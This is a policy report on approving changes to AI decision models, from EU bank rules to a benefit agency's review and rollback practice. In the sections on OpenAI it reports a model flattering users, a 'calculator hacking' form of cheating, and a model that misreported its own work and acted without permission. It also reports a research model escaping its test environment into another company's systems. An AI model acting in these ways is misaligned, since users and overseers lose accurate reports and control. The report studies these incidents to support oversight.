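EU banks may use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans, with their supervisor's permission. The safer the loans appear, the less capital a bank must hold against losses. Supervisors measure the overall risk through risk-weighted exposures, a total in which riskier loans count for more. A bank could therefore save money by changing its model so that the same loans look safer.

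A 2014 regulation uses descriptions of changes and numerical thresholds to sort model changes into those that need permission, those that need two months' notice and those that banks can report afterwards. The European Banking Authority's *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026) proposes a revision that relies more on the thresholds. The authority submitted the draft to the European Commission on 30 March 2026, and the 2014 version applies until the Commission adopts a new one.

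| What the bank must do under the draft | Numerical test | A change at this level whatever the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain permission | risk-weighted exposures fall by at least 15% for the loans the model covers, or by at least 1.5% for the whole banking group | replacing a simple linear model with a neural network |
| Give two months' notice | they fall by at least 5% for the loans the model covers | making the bank's own validation tests more lenient |
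| Report afterwards, at least once a year | any other result | none |

Suppose a model covers €10 billion of a group's €200 billion in risk-weighted exposures. A change that cuts the €10 billion by 8%, to €9.2 billion, requires notice. A 16% cut, to €8.4 billion, requires permission. If the model covered €60 billion, a cut of only 5% would require permission, because it would remove €3 billion, or 1.5% of the group's total.

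These tests count only falls, because supervisors worry most about banks holding too little capital. A change that makes loans look 20% riskier passes, although it could lead the bank to refuse many more borrowers. A change that rates half the borrowers as safer and half as riskier also passes if the total stays the same. The draft partly closes this gap by requiring permission for a change that fundamentally reorders borrowers or moves them between risk grades, but it lets each bank define "fundamental".

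The EBA wants fewer applications for permission because they have taken up supervisors' time and delayed improvements to models. Under the draft, a bank that changes how staff override the model's ratings would usually notify its supervisor instead of seeking permission. The same would apply to adding or removing a risk factor, unless that significantly changes how the model ranks borrowers or crosses a numerical threshold.

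A separate regulation sets out when a change to a market-risk model (one that estimates losses from price movements) counts as material. It took effect on 3 November 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1311* (2025).

### Three levels for the benefit agency

The agency can combine these approaches. It can treat a new purpose as a material change regardless of numerical results, as the AI Act does, and approve predictable changes through a plan, as the FDA does. For all other changes, it can use a numerical test, as bank supervisors do.

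For the numerical test, staff run last month's 10,000 claims through both the current system and the proposed one. They count the claims whose recommendation changes, plus those that switch from human review to automatic decision or the reverse. The EBA's draft likewise compares the same loans at the same date, so that new customers don't distort the result. Staff don't need to know the correct decision on each claim, as they would to measure accuracy, and a computer can run the comparison overnight. The test shows how many people a change affects but not whether their decisions improve. The evidence behind the sign-off has to show that.

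Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so staff should run the current version twice to see how many claims get a different decision by chance. If 20 of the 10,000 claims (0.2%) do, a new version that changes the decision on 25 has had no clear effect.

| Level | Which changes belong here | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | fewer than 0.5% of claims change, and no condition below applies | log the change and the test result |
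| Notify | 0.5% to 2% of claims change, or an approved plan covers the change | tell the system's owner ten working days ahead, so the owner can object |
| Approve first | at least 2% of claims change, or at least 10% in any group the agency tracks; or the change brings a new purpose, group of people, kind of input or supplier version, or weakens a safeguard | wait for sign-off |

The agency has to choose the percentages, but it can calculate how much each could raise the error rate. About 2% of its automatic decisions are already wrong. If a change altered 2% of decisions and made them all wrong, the error rate would double to 4%. A change that altered 0.5% of decisions could raise it to at most 2.5%. With 300 audits a month, the agency would need about 17 months to detect that rise, so it shouldn't set the limit for "record only" much above 0.5%.

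Lower limits would catch more harmful changes but could recreate the delays that the EBA wants to reduce. An agency that takes six weeks to approve every change, even a spelling correction, will take longer to fix known faults, and its staff will look for reasons to call changes minor.

The condition for groups matters because a change with a small overall effect can fall mostly on one group. A change that alters 100 of 10,000 decisions affects only 1% overall, but if 80 of those 100 concern the agency's 400 couriers, it alters a fifth of the decisions about couriers.

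The EBA's draft has two more rules worth copying. If a bank is unsure how to classify a change, it must choose the highest level that could apply. The bank's validation staff must also assess the classification, so it doesn't depend only on the team that wants the change.

### Four changes, classified

Whether a prompt edit needs approval does not depend on its length. If staff ask the language model to write dates in another format and 24 claims change, they only record the edit. Replacing "usual income" with "latest income" changes 240 claims, or 2.4%, and needs approval.

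The agency can approve monthly retraining once, through a plan like those for medical AI. The plan might allow staff to retrain the statistical model on the latest three years of audited claims, with the same features and the same type of model. Staff could use a new version if it makes no more errors than the current one on claims held back for testing, does not make noticeably more errors on any tracked group's claims, and stays below both percentages at which a change needs approval. Each month, staff notify the owner if the new version passes and keep the old version if it fails.

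A new version of the supplier's language model needs approval even if it changes the outcome of only a few claims, because it may make errors in cases where reviewers have learned to trust the old version. The earlier comparison of two Gemini versions found a 5.7% rate of new errors. At that rate, about 560 of the agency's 9,800 correct decisions a month would become wrong, although benefit claims may differ from the document searches in that test.

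The agency also wants to extend the system to students. This needs approval even though it requires no technical change, because student loans and summer jobs produce kinds of income that the model has rarely processed. The numerical test shows no effect because last month's claims included no students.

The EBA's draft handles extensions separately for this reason. A bank needs permission to apply a model to additional loans unless it can show that the model and its data represent them. It also needs permission if the new loans' risk-weighted exposures equal at least 15% of those the model already covers. Adding 1,200 students a month would increase the agency's number of claims by only 12%, but the agency would struggle to show that its existing data represent these students. The Federal Reserve advises banks that extend a model beyond its original use to consider further analysis and review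 their existing controls.

Under the AI Act, the answer could depend on what the provider wrote, because the "intended purpose" includes the context and conditions of use described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If the instructions read "for adults who are working or seeking work", adding students probably changes the purpose, but if they read "for benefit claimants", it may not. CERRE wants the AI Office to clarify cases like these, where an organisation widens a use that the Act already lists as high-risk.

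### Small changes that add up

Suppose each monthly retraining changes the decisions on 0.9% of claims compared with the month before. Because some decisions later change back, the total difference from the version the agency last approved might be 0.9% after one month, 1.6% after two and 2.2% after three. Staff who compare each version only with the previous one would never ask for approval. They should compare each new version with the last approved one, which would send the third retraining to approval.

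Banks could exploit the same weakness. If a bank makes three changes that each cut a model's risk-weighted exposures by 6%, each alone requires only notice, but together they cut exposures by 17% (1 − 0.94³), which requires permission. The EBA's draft prohibits banks from splitting one material change into smaller ones and requires them to assess modifications of the same kind together. However, if a change takes more than a year to introduce, a bank may assess its parts separately, provided this makes the work more efficient and the bank notifies the supervisor of its schedule.

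The AI Act says less about small updates that add up to a substantial change. In the negotiations, the European Parliament's definition of a substantial modification covered "a modification or a series of modifications", according to Digital Policy Alert. The final Act refers only to "a change", so a provider could argue that it should judge each update alone. A CERRE paper suggests checking periodically whether small updates have together become substantial, though it warns about the extra burden. It also argues that routine updates should generally stay outside the rules. Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from that, are among the CERRE members that supported the series of papers, although CERRE says its members bear no responsibility for the paper's contents.

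The check takes the agency little effort as long as the approved version still runs. If a supplier switches off an old language model, staff can no longer compare it with a new one. They should therefore keep a fixed regression test, a set of closed claims to run through every version, along with the approved version's answers. The agency might use 500 randomly chosen claims to measure change and add 100 with known difficulties, such as back payments and blurred rent agreements. As with planted files, staff have to update the expected answers when the law changes.

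Changing one model can also affect other systems that use its output. CERRE describes a hospital in which one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients, and the change falls within an approved plan. But the second system's makers tested it with the old estimates, so it may now raise too many or too few alarms, even though it hasn't changed itself. The agency's record of a change should list every other system that uses the model's output, and staff should test those systems too.

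### Systems that keep learning

The agency's monthly retraining produces separate versions that staff can test before use. Some systems instead update while running, for example after every override, so staff have no finished version to approve.

Under the AI Act, changes to a system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the system must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

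An organisation can approve those limits instead of each version. They should cover what the system may learn from, how far its decisions may move and what happens if it goes too far. The agency might save a copy every night and run the 500 random claims from its regression test through it. If ten or more answers differ from the approved ones, the software returns to the last copy that passed and stops learning until someone investigates.

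Such a system can also learn reviewers' mistakes. Letting it learn only from overrides that an auditor has confirmed is safer but makes it slower to adapt.

### Emergency fixes

Waiting for approval sometimes does more harm than making a quick fix without it. Suppose the system starts to misread rent agreements, and 50 of the 500 affected claims each month get a wrong automatic decision. Sending all 500 to reviewers costs $2,500 a month. If each error does $200 of harm and reviewers catch 40 of them, they prevent $8,000 of harm. The net saving is $5,500 a month, so each week of delay costs about $1,300.

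The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may urgently need to use a model before validating it. It advises the bank to pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

In an emergency, agency staff may tighten controls on the system without prior approval but may not loosen them. They may immediately send more claims to reviewers, switch off a feature or stop automatic decisions, as long as they notify the owner the same day. They need approval to raise the review threshold or let the system decide new kinds of claim, however urgent the backlog. Similarly, the EBA lets banks report stricter validation tests after introducing them but requires notice before banks make the tests more lenient.

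Every emergency fix, like a temporary change to the threshold, needs an end date, perhaps two weeks away, by which someone has to approve, replace or remove it. Going back to the previous model version also counts as a change, and reviewers need to hear about it before it happens.

### When the supplier changes the model

An organisation that uses a language model over the internet can often choose between a model name that always points to the latest version and one that points to a fixed version. Choosing the fixed version, called version pinning, lets the organisation decide when to change versions, though suppliers eventually retire old ones. Other parts of the system may still change, such as the supplier's content filters or the software that turns scanned pages into text.

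The agency can look for unannounced changes by running its 500 random claims through the model every week. If 0.2% of answers vary by chance, it should expect about one difference from the approved answers. It could raise an alarm at five or more differences, which would happen by chance about once in five years. If an update raised the share of different answers to 2%, the test would have about a 97% chance of catching it in the first week. At 1%, the chance would be about 56%.

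Suppliers can also change how reviewers work without changing the decision model. A supplier might add an AI summary to the program reviewers use to open files, and reviewers might then read the summary instead of the payslips. The Council on Criminal Justice advises justice agencies to treat an AI feature in an existing non-AI product as a new deployment. Under the agency's classification, the summary would need approval as a new kind of input to the decision.

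CERRE finds that the AI Act says little about how companies in a supply chain should tell each other about modifications. Colorado's law will require developers to give notice of material updates, but it sets no minimum period before the update arrives. The agency therefore needs its own contract terms:

- at least 90 days' notice before the supplier replaces or retires a version, with both versions available during that time;
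- notice of changes to filters, default settings and document-reading software, as well as to the model;
- permission to run the regression test on the new version before it handles real claims;
- a period after the switch in which the agency can return to the old version.

Thirty days would be too short for a large update. In the earlier comparison of two model versions, staff had to read 170 files to find the new errors. At an hour per file, two people who can each spare 30 hours a week would need almost three weeks. They would then have to prepare examples, retrain and retest twenty reviewers, and check the review threshold.

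A small agency may not be able to persuade a large supplier to accept these terms. It could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, where no supplier can replace it without the agency's knowledge. The agency would then have to handle security and maintenance itself, and decide when the model is too old to keep.

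## Who should approve a model change, and on what evidence?

A material change needs approval from someone who understands the evidence, gains nothing from the launch and has the power to stop it. The evidence should show how the old and new versions handle the same cases, which groups would do worse under the new one, and whether the reviewers are ready for it.

### Effective challenge in bank supervision

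Bank supervisors call this kind of scrutiny "effective challenge". In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC described it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and bring about changes. They wrote that it depended on "incentives, competence, and influence". Critics had stronger incentives if they worked separately from the developers and if the bank's pay and culture rewarded criticism. Their influence came from formal authority, standing in the bank and support from senior managers.

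The Federal Reserve's 2026 definition keeps the three qualities but drops the advice on pay and culture. Reviewers should have the expertise to criticise a model, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the standing to get it changed. At the benefit agency, the statistician who built the model has the expertise but is not independent, because he or she wants to see it in use. An auditor from another department is independent but may lack the expertise to notice that the test claims include no scanned documents. A junior analyst may notice the omission but lack the standing to get a reply from the director.

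The 2026 text also states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is only partly a change from the 2011 guidance, which already judged independence by actions and outcomes, and let developers do some of the validation if an independent person reviewed their work critically. But the 2011 guidance started from the rule that validators should generally have no responsibility for building or using the model. The 2026 text does not start from this rule, though it warns of conflicts of interest between development and validation groups.

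The supervisors have a point, because a separate department can still approve everything it receives. But outsiders have to read the reviews to judge their rigour, which takes longer than the few minutes needed to check an organisation chart. The Federal Reserve gives part of that job to internal auditors, who should assess whether the validation is rigorous and effective rather than repeat it.

### The warnings that OpenAI overruled in 2025

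On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the evidence the company had before the launch. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and a small share of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. None of them named flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company chose to rely on the test and trial results over the testers' impressions.

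The expert testers did not have enough influence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models has a section against flattery. The testers' doubts therefore concerned a rule that OpenAI already had but did not test the model against before launch.

The user trial was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it used the same kind of ratings to judge the trial. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on this test whether or not its answers had improved. The benefit agency would make the same mistake if it trained a model on reviewers' overrides and then judged it by how rarely reviewers override it. That measure would count every error reviewers missed as a correct decision.

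OpenAI also reported that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the flattery together. An approver therefore needs test results for the combined changes.

Two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and the next day began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It also promised to add tests for flattery, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations.

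A doubt that a reviewer can't explain could delay a model change for a fixed time while staff investigate. If such doubts could block changes for good, an agency might never improve its model. Suppose a reviewer tries the new model for a day and finds its refusals strange but can't say why. The approver could delay the switch by a week while a colleague reads 50 of the refusals. If the new model would prevent 50 wrong decisions a month, each costing $200, the delay would cost about $2,300.

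### Owner, risk function or committee

The product owner, who runs the claims system day to day, knows the claims best and can decide fastest. Because the owner answers for both delays and errors, they may also weigh the two more sensibly than people who answer for only one. But organisations usually judge product owners by launch dates and queue lengths, and an owner who has spent six months on a new model will tend to read mixed evidence as favourable.

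An independent risk function is a team that checks models but does not build or use them. It has nothing to gain from a launch, and it may remember that a similar change went wrong in another department. But its incentives favor delay, because people will blame it for approving a bad model, and hardly anyone will notice the errors that continue while it holds up a good one. In the example above, three months of extra questions would cost $30,000. If the team doesn't know the claims well, it may ask for more documents when it should be reading files.

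A committee can bring together a lawyer, a statistician and an experienced reviewer, and is harder for one manager to pressure. It works best on changes that raise a legal question or affect several systems. However, its members may all rely on a summary written by the team that wants the change, and each may assume that somebody else has checked the figures. If the committee meets once a quarter, a request waits six weeks on average.

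Someone other than the committee can make the decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks from its most capable models, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions. By August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

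These arguments rest on incentives rather than measured results. For the benefit agency, they favour having the product owner propose the change, someone who did not work on it check the evidence, and a named official outside the claims team decide. The owner may appeal in writing to the agency's head. A committee would review only changes that affect other systems or raise a legal question. A small organisation may have nobody with all three qualities, but it can borrow a statistician from elsewhere and rely on its director for the authority.

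### One approval, step by step

Suppose the agency wants to replace its model with one that also reads scanned documents. The current model uses the rent that claimants type into the form, while the new one would take it from the scanned agreement.

The claims team starts with a change request that states what will change, why, and what result the team expects. An alarm from the monthly audits can also open a request but should not be able to approve one. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) proposes this division for software that forecasts medicine sales, where monitoring may start the evaluation of a new model but may not authorise its release.

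Staff then classify the change. The new model uses a new kind of input and alters more than 2% of recommendations, so it needs approval before use.

Next they run both models on last month's 10,000 claims. Staff read the files for all 250 claims on which the recommendations differ, since they need the new errors for retraining anyway. They find that the new model is right on 170 and the old one on 80. Based on audits, the old model makes about 280 wrong recommendations a month, so the new model would make about 190 (280 − 170 + 80).

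A random 100 of the 250 would very probably have been enough to show which model was better. If staff had instead audited separate random samples of the old and new models' recommendations, they would have needed about 3,500 files in each sample for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Reviewers see some of the wrong recommendations and catch 80% of those, which cuts wrong decisions from 200 a month to 150. The results are less even across groups.

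| Claims | Number a month | Wrong decisions, old model | Wrong decisions, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular pay | 1,200 | 60 | 20 |
| Scanned rent agreement | 500 | 10 | 25 |
| All others | 8,300 | 130 | 105 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 150 |

The old model was right on 20 rent claims that the new model got wrong, and the new model was right on 5 that the old one got wrong. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The new model also underestimates the risk of error on these claims, so none of them reaches a reviewer.

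The approver also needs to know how many claims will reach reviewers. The new model refers 800 a month, down from 1,000. If the agency also sends reviewers all 500 rent claims, the total rises to 1,300. Reviewers have time for only 1,000, so the agency would have to find another 50 hours of reviewer time a month. The 500 reviews cost $2,500, so they are worthwhile if reviewers catch at least 13 of the 25 errors.

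Whether the reviewers will catch the misreadings depends on their retraining. In the retest, the twenty reviewers together caught 80 of 100 planted misreadings. At that rate, they would catch 20 of the 25, saving $4,000. If they had caught only 20 of the 100, they would be expected to catch 5 of the 25. That would save $1,000 for $2,500 of work, so the approver should postpone the switch.

Refusing the change would leave 50 avoidable errors a month, but approving it without conditions would more than double the errors on rent claims. The approver therefore agrees to it on condition that every claim with a scanned rent agreement goes to a reviewer and that the extra hours are available from the first day. Wrong decisions should then fall to about 130 a month.

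### What a replay leaves out

Old cases predict a new model's behaviour only if the test resembles live use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one after a user's message, and had the candidate model write the next reply. Another model then searched the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they repeated the measurement on real conversations to check their forecasts. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

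For misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. In the cases involving banned content, such as sexual material, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the deliberately difficult prompts that OpenAI also uses to test for such content. The replay was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did better than assuming no change for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It forecast that one kind, a form of cheating that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2.

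Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the live one. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The agency could have the same problem if it tests the new model on clean scans from its archive but claimants send phone photos taken in poor light.

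*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes similar tests at the digital bank Nubank, which tries out changes to its customer service AI on simulated customers. Simulating 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught broken links between the AI and the software it operates. But during these tests, any tool that could alter a customer's account returns a made-up response. The simulation therefore can't reveal slow responses or faults in the real account systems, and Nubank combines it with tests on live customers.

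### Limited release, rollback and a later check

Because a replay can miss such faults, the agency first uses the new model in one office that handles a quarter of the claims. If such a fault raises the error rate by five percentage points, it causes about 125 extra wrong decisions a month in that office, compared with the 500 it would cause across the agency.

If staff move that month's 300 audits to the first office, they should expect about four errors at the planned rate of 1.3%, and about nineteen if the fault is present. An alarm set at ten errors would almost certainly catch the fault. But it would have only about a 22% chance of catching a rise to 2.5%, so a first month without an alarm rules out only a large rise in errors.

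For a system that depends on human review, trying the new model in one office first is probably safer than sending it a random quarter of all claims. The random split would give a fairer comparison, since offices differ, but every reviewer would have to remember the weaknesses of two models.

Before the release, staff save a rollback point, which is a copy of everything they would need to return to the old arrangement. It includes the old model, its instructions, the review threshold and the reviewers' notes on known errors. The approver also decides in advance what result would trigger a rollback and who may order one at a weekend. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, so the agency should also have a faster stopgap, such as suspending all automatic refusals.

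Rolling back a model does not reverse the decisions the new version has already made. People it wrongly refused remain unpaid until someone reopens their claims, so staff need a list of every claim the new version decided and a plan for checking them.

Three months later, somebody compares the forecasts in the request with what happened. The number of referrals is easy to check, but the error rate is harder because 900 audits would find about 12 errors at the planned 1.3% and 18 at the old 2%, too close to tell apart reliably. If the old model still runs, staff can get a better answer by putting the latest claims through both versions again and reading a random 100 of those on which the versions differ.

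### The approval record

The agency can fit the whole decision on one page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change and reason | Model 5 replaces model 4, which often misjudges irregular pay; model 5 also reads scanned documents |
| Requested by | Head of the claims team |
| Classification | Approve first: new kind of input, and 250 of 10,000 recommendations change |
| Old and new on the same claims | New model right on 170 of the 250, old model on 80 |
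| Wrong decisions a month | 200 now; 150 expected, or 130 with condition 1 |
| Group that does worse | Scanned rent agreements, from 10 errors to 25 before condition 1 |
| Referrals a month | 1,000 now; 800 expected, or 1,300 with condition 1 |
| Reviewers | All twenty retrained; they caught 80 of 100 planted errors |
| Open objection | A reviewer doubts that the model can read handwritten agreements; the test had only six |
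| Decision | Approved. Condition 1: every scanned rent agreement goes to a reviewer. Condition 2: 50 more reviewer hours a month from the first day |
| Release | One office, a quarter of claims, for four weeks; wider use needs a second signature |
| Rollback | Return to model 4 at ten errors in 300 audits; the duty manager may order it |
| Later check | After three months, by someone outside the claims team |
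| Names and date | The person who checked the evidence and the official who approved |

With the line for objections, the person who signs will see a doubt like that of OpenAI's testers, and staff will know where to look during the first month. If the forecasts change after approval, the original figures should stay visible, as Kazemzadeh and Naderi require when a planner adjusts a sales forecast, so that the later check doesn't compare the results with figures that somebody has already corrected. The agency should also keep records of refused requests, so that a team can't submit the same change to a different official without anyone noticing.

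### Using a model before validation is complete

Sometimes an organisation can't wait for all this evidence. Suppose a flood hits the region and the legislature creates an emergency payment that starts in ten days. The agency expects 20,000 claims. At ten minutes per claim, its twenty reviewers would need more than four weeks of full-time work to review them all. The agency's model could handle many of the claims, but nobody has tested it on flood damage.

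The emergency rule from the previous section does not help, because it lets staff tighten controls without approval, and this change would loosen them. The bank guidance allows a model to be used before validation when there is an urgent business need, with limits or closer monitoring. Those controls should reflect which mistakes do the most harm. Here the approver might let the model grant clear claims but never refuse one, because a wrong refusal would be harder on a family that has lost its home than a wrong grant would be on the agency. The model could decide 1,000 claims at first, and staff would fully check a random 100 of them. If they found no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 3%, and the approver could raise the limit.

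The official who approves ordinary changes should also approve emergency ones, because a team that can declare its own emergencies will declare more of them. The record should list the tests not yet done, who will do them and the date the approval expires. Reviewers and the staff who answer claimants' calls need to know that the model has not been tested on these claims.

### When the change is a new general model

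In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

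In 2025 OpenAI used its tests for deception mainly to track progress, and they seldom blocked a launch. In 2026 poor results on deception helped to stop one. The promises made after the GPT-4o update may have contributed to this change, as may a more serious incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI research model broke out of its isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its requirements for training, testing and release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the policy it published that November.

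Under that policy, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents even before they continue training their most advanced models. A general model with access to tools can do harm while it is being tested, but the benefit agency's candidate model can't hurt a claimant during a replay as long as its output goes only to a test file.

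The agency can also approve a flawed model with conditions that a developer of general-purpose models would struggle to copy. It knows that the new errors are concentrated in 500 claims, so it can send all those claims to a person. OpenAI can't know in advance which of its users' tasks will lead a model to exceed its instructions. It can add monitoring and filters, but if it doubts that they will catch enough of these cases, it has to improve the model or withhold it.

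The agency also has an advantage in testing, because it can usually work out the right answer from benefit law and the claimant's file. People want different things from a chatbot, and OpenAI admits that one default personality can't suit them all. But a claimant can't choose another benefit agency, whereas someone who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with OpenAI's decision but objects to a private company making it. The objection raises the question of independence on a larger scale, since a company that withholds a model loses the income from it. A public agency that approves its own model has a similar conflict of interest, though claimants can at least appeal against its decisions.

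A developer's approval can't replace the agency's own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers health questions, false statements, deception and attempts to get around the model's safeguards, among other topics, and includes tests by outside organisations. An agency can use such results to rule out an unsuitable model. But it has to run the comparison on its own claims to learn how often the model misreads a photographed rent agreement and whether the agency's reviewers would notice.

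## Do these routines improve decisions, or only produce records?

Suppose the benefit agency can produce a signed annual review, four sets of calibration results and an approval form for every model change of the past year. These records show that the routines took place, but not whether the reviews found faults in the system, whether anyone repaired them, or whether fewer claimants got a wrong decision as a result.

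Regulators and researchers can learn whether a routine takes place by asking for documents and watching people work. They can learn whether it finds faults only if someone repeats the check independently or plants faults with known answers. Only a comparison of error rates with and without the routine can show whether it improves decisions. Field evidence from Britain and New York includes a good deal about what organisations do, some information about what their checks miss and almost nothing about error rates.

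### British employers and the candidates nobody read

More than 30 employers talked voluntarily to the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) concludes that many of them were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement. Most had described their tools as decision support, in which software scores the candidates and a hiring manager chooses.

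In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool rates each candidate green, amber or red, and the manager has been trained to review every score. In practice the manager concentrates on the greens, opens some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicks the button to reject.

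The number of applications helps explain this. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Reading each one for ten minutes would take almost 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, and the company buys the tool to avoid that work. Reviewers still read the strongest candidates' applications carefully, but not those of candidates with low scores, who would gain most from a second look.

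Because the employers mistakenly believed that people were making the decisions, they had also not introduced the safeguards that British law requires for solely automated decisions, although many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection.

The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* describes another employer that had no evidence of periodic reviews of its tool's decisions and did not track how often a reviewer offered a job to someone with a red score. Keeping that count would take almost no work. If 5,000 candidates get a red score and none reaches an interview, either the tool is extremely accurate or nobody is reading their applications.

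Some employers did better by running trials before using a tool, and a few regularly reviewed its results for bias. In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO suggests that other employers consider reviewing results for bias every month.

These employers volunteered, so they may be more careful than most. The ICO did not audit them, and it examined processes, not outcomes, so nobody knows how many good candidates the tools rejected. Its findings are still more informative than a survey asking organisations whether they check, because the manager who glances at the reds could honestly answer yes. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites such a survey, in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output and only 2% reported no oversight.

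### A yearly audit that most employers may not need

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required an employer that screens candidates with an automated tool to have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a briefing from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, states that the employer must complete this audit within the year before it uses the tool. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

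The main result of a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

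*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched for the documents of 391 employers five months after enforcement of the law began, and found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for example because its score counts for more than any other criterion. Two employers can therefore use the same software when only one needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required.

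Employers also have a reason to avoid auditing their systems. A violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit with poor results could help candidates or federal regulators bring a much larger discrimination case.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor from 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool or posted a new report that the researchers did not find, so the true renewal rate could be higher. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones. If so, those employers had a new audit each year, as the law requires, but it could not have detected anything that had changed since the previous one.

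### Audits that cannot find the fault

In 16% of the reports, the auditors used test data instead of real applicants' records. Some assigned randomly generated scores to invented applicants. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratio is near 1 no matter how the tool treats real people.

Missing data caused a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose that in the example above the tool also assessed 20 people who did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, women's impact ratio could range from 0.67, if the tool rejected them all (a selection rate of 40/120), to 1.0, if it advanced them all. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That share was 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups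 as the others.

Even so, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The student investigators' study had found that 96% of ratios were above that level. Both results can be true because each audit reports many ratios. If an audit had twenty ratios, each with an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, at least one would be low 56% of the time. Neither figure shows whether anything changed afterwards, since the law doesn't require employers to act on a low ratio.

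The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same documents and found at least 17 potential problems. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The city relied mainly on complaints to discover violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its helpline about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. The city has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

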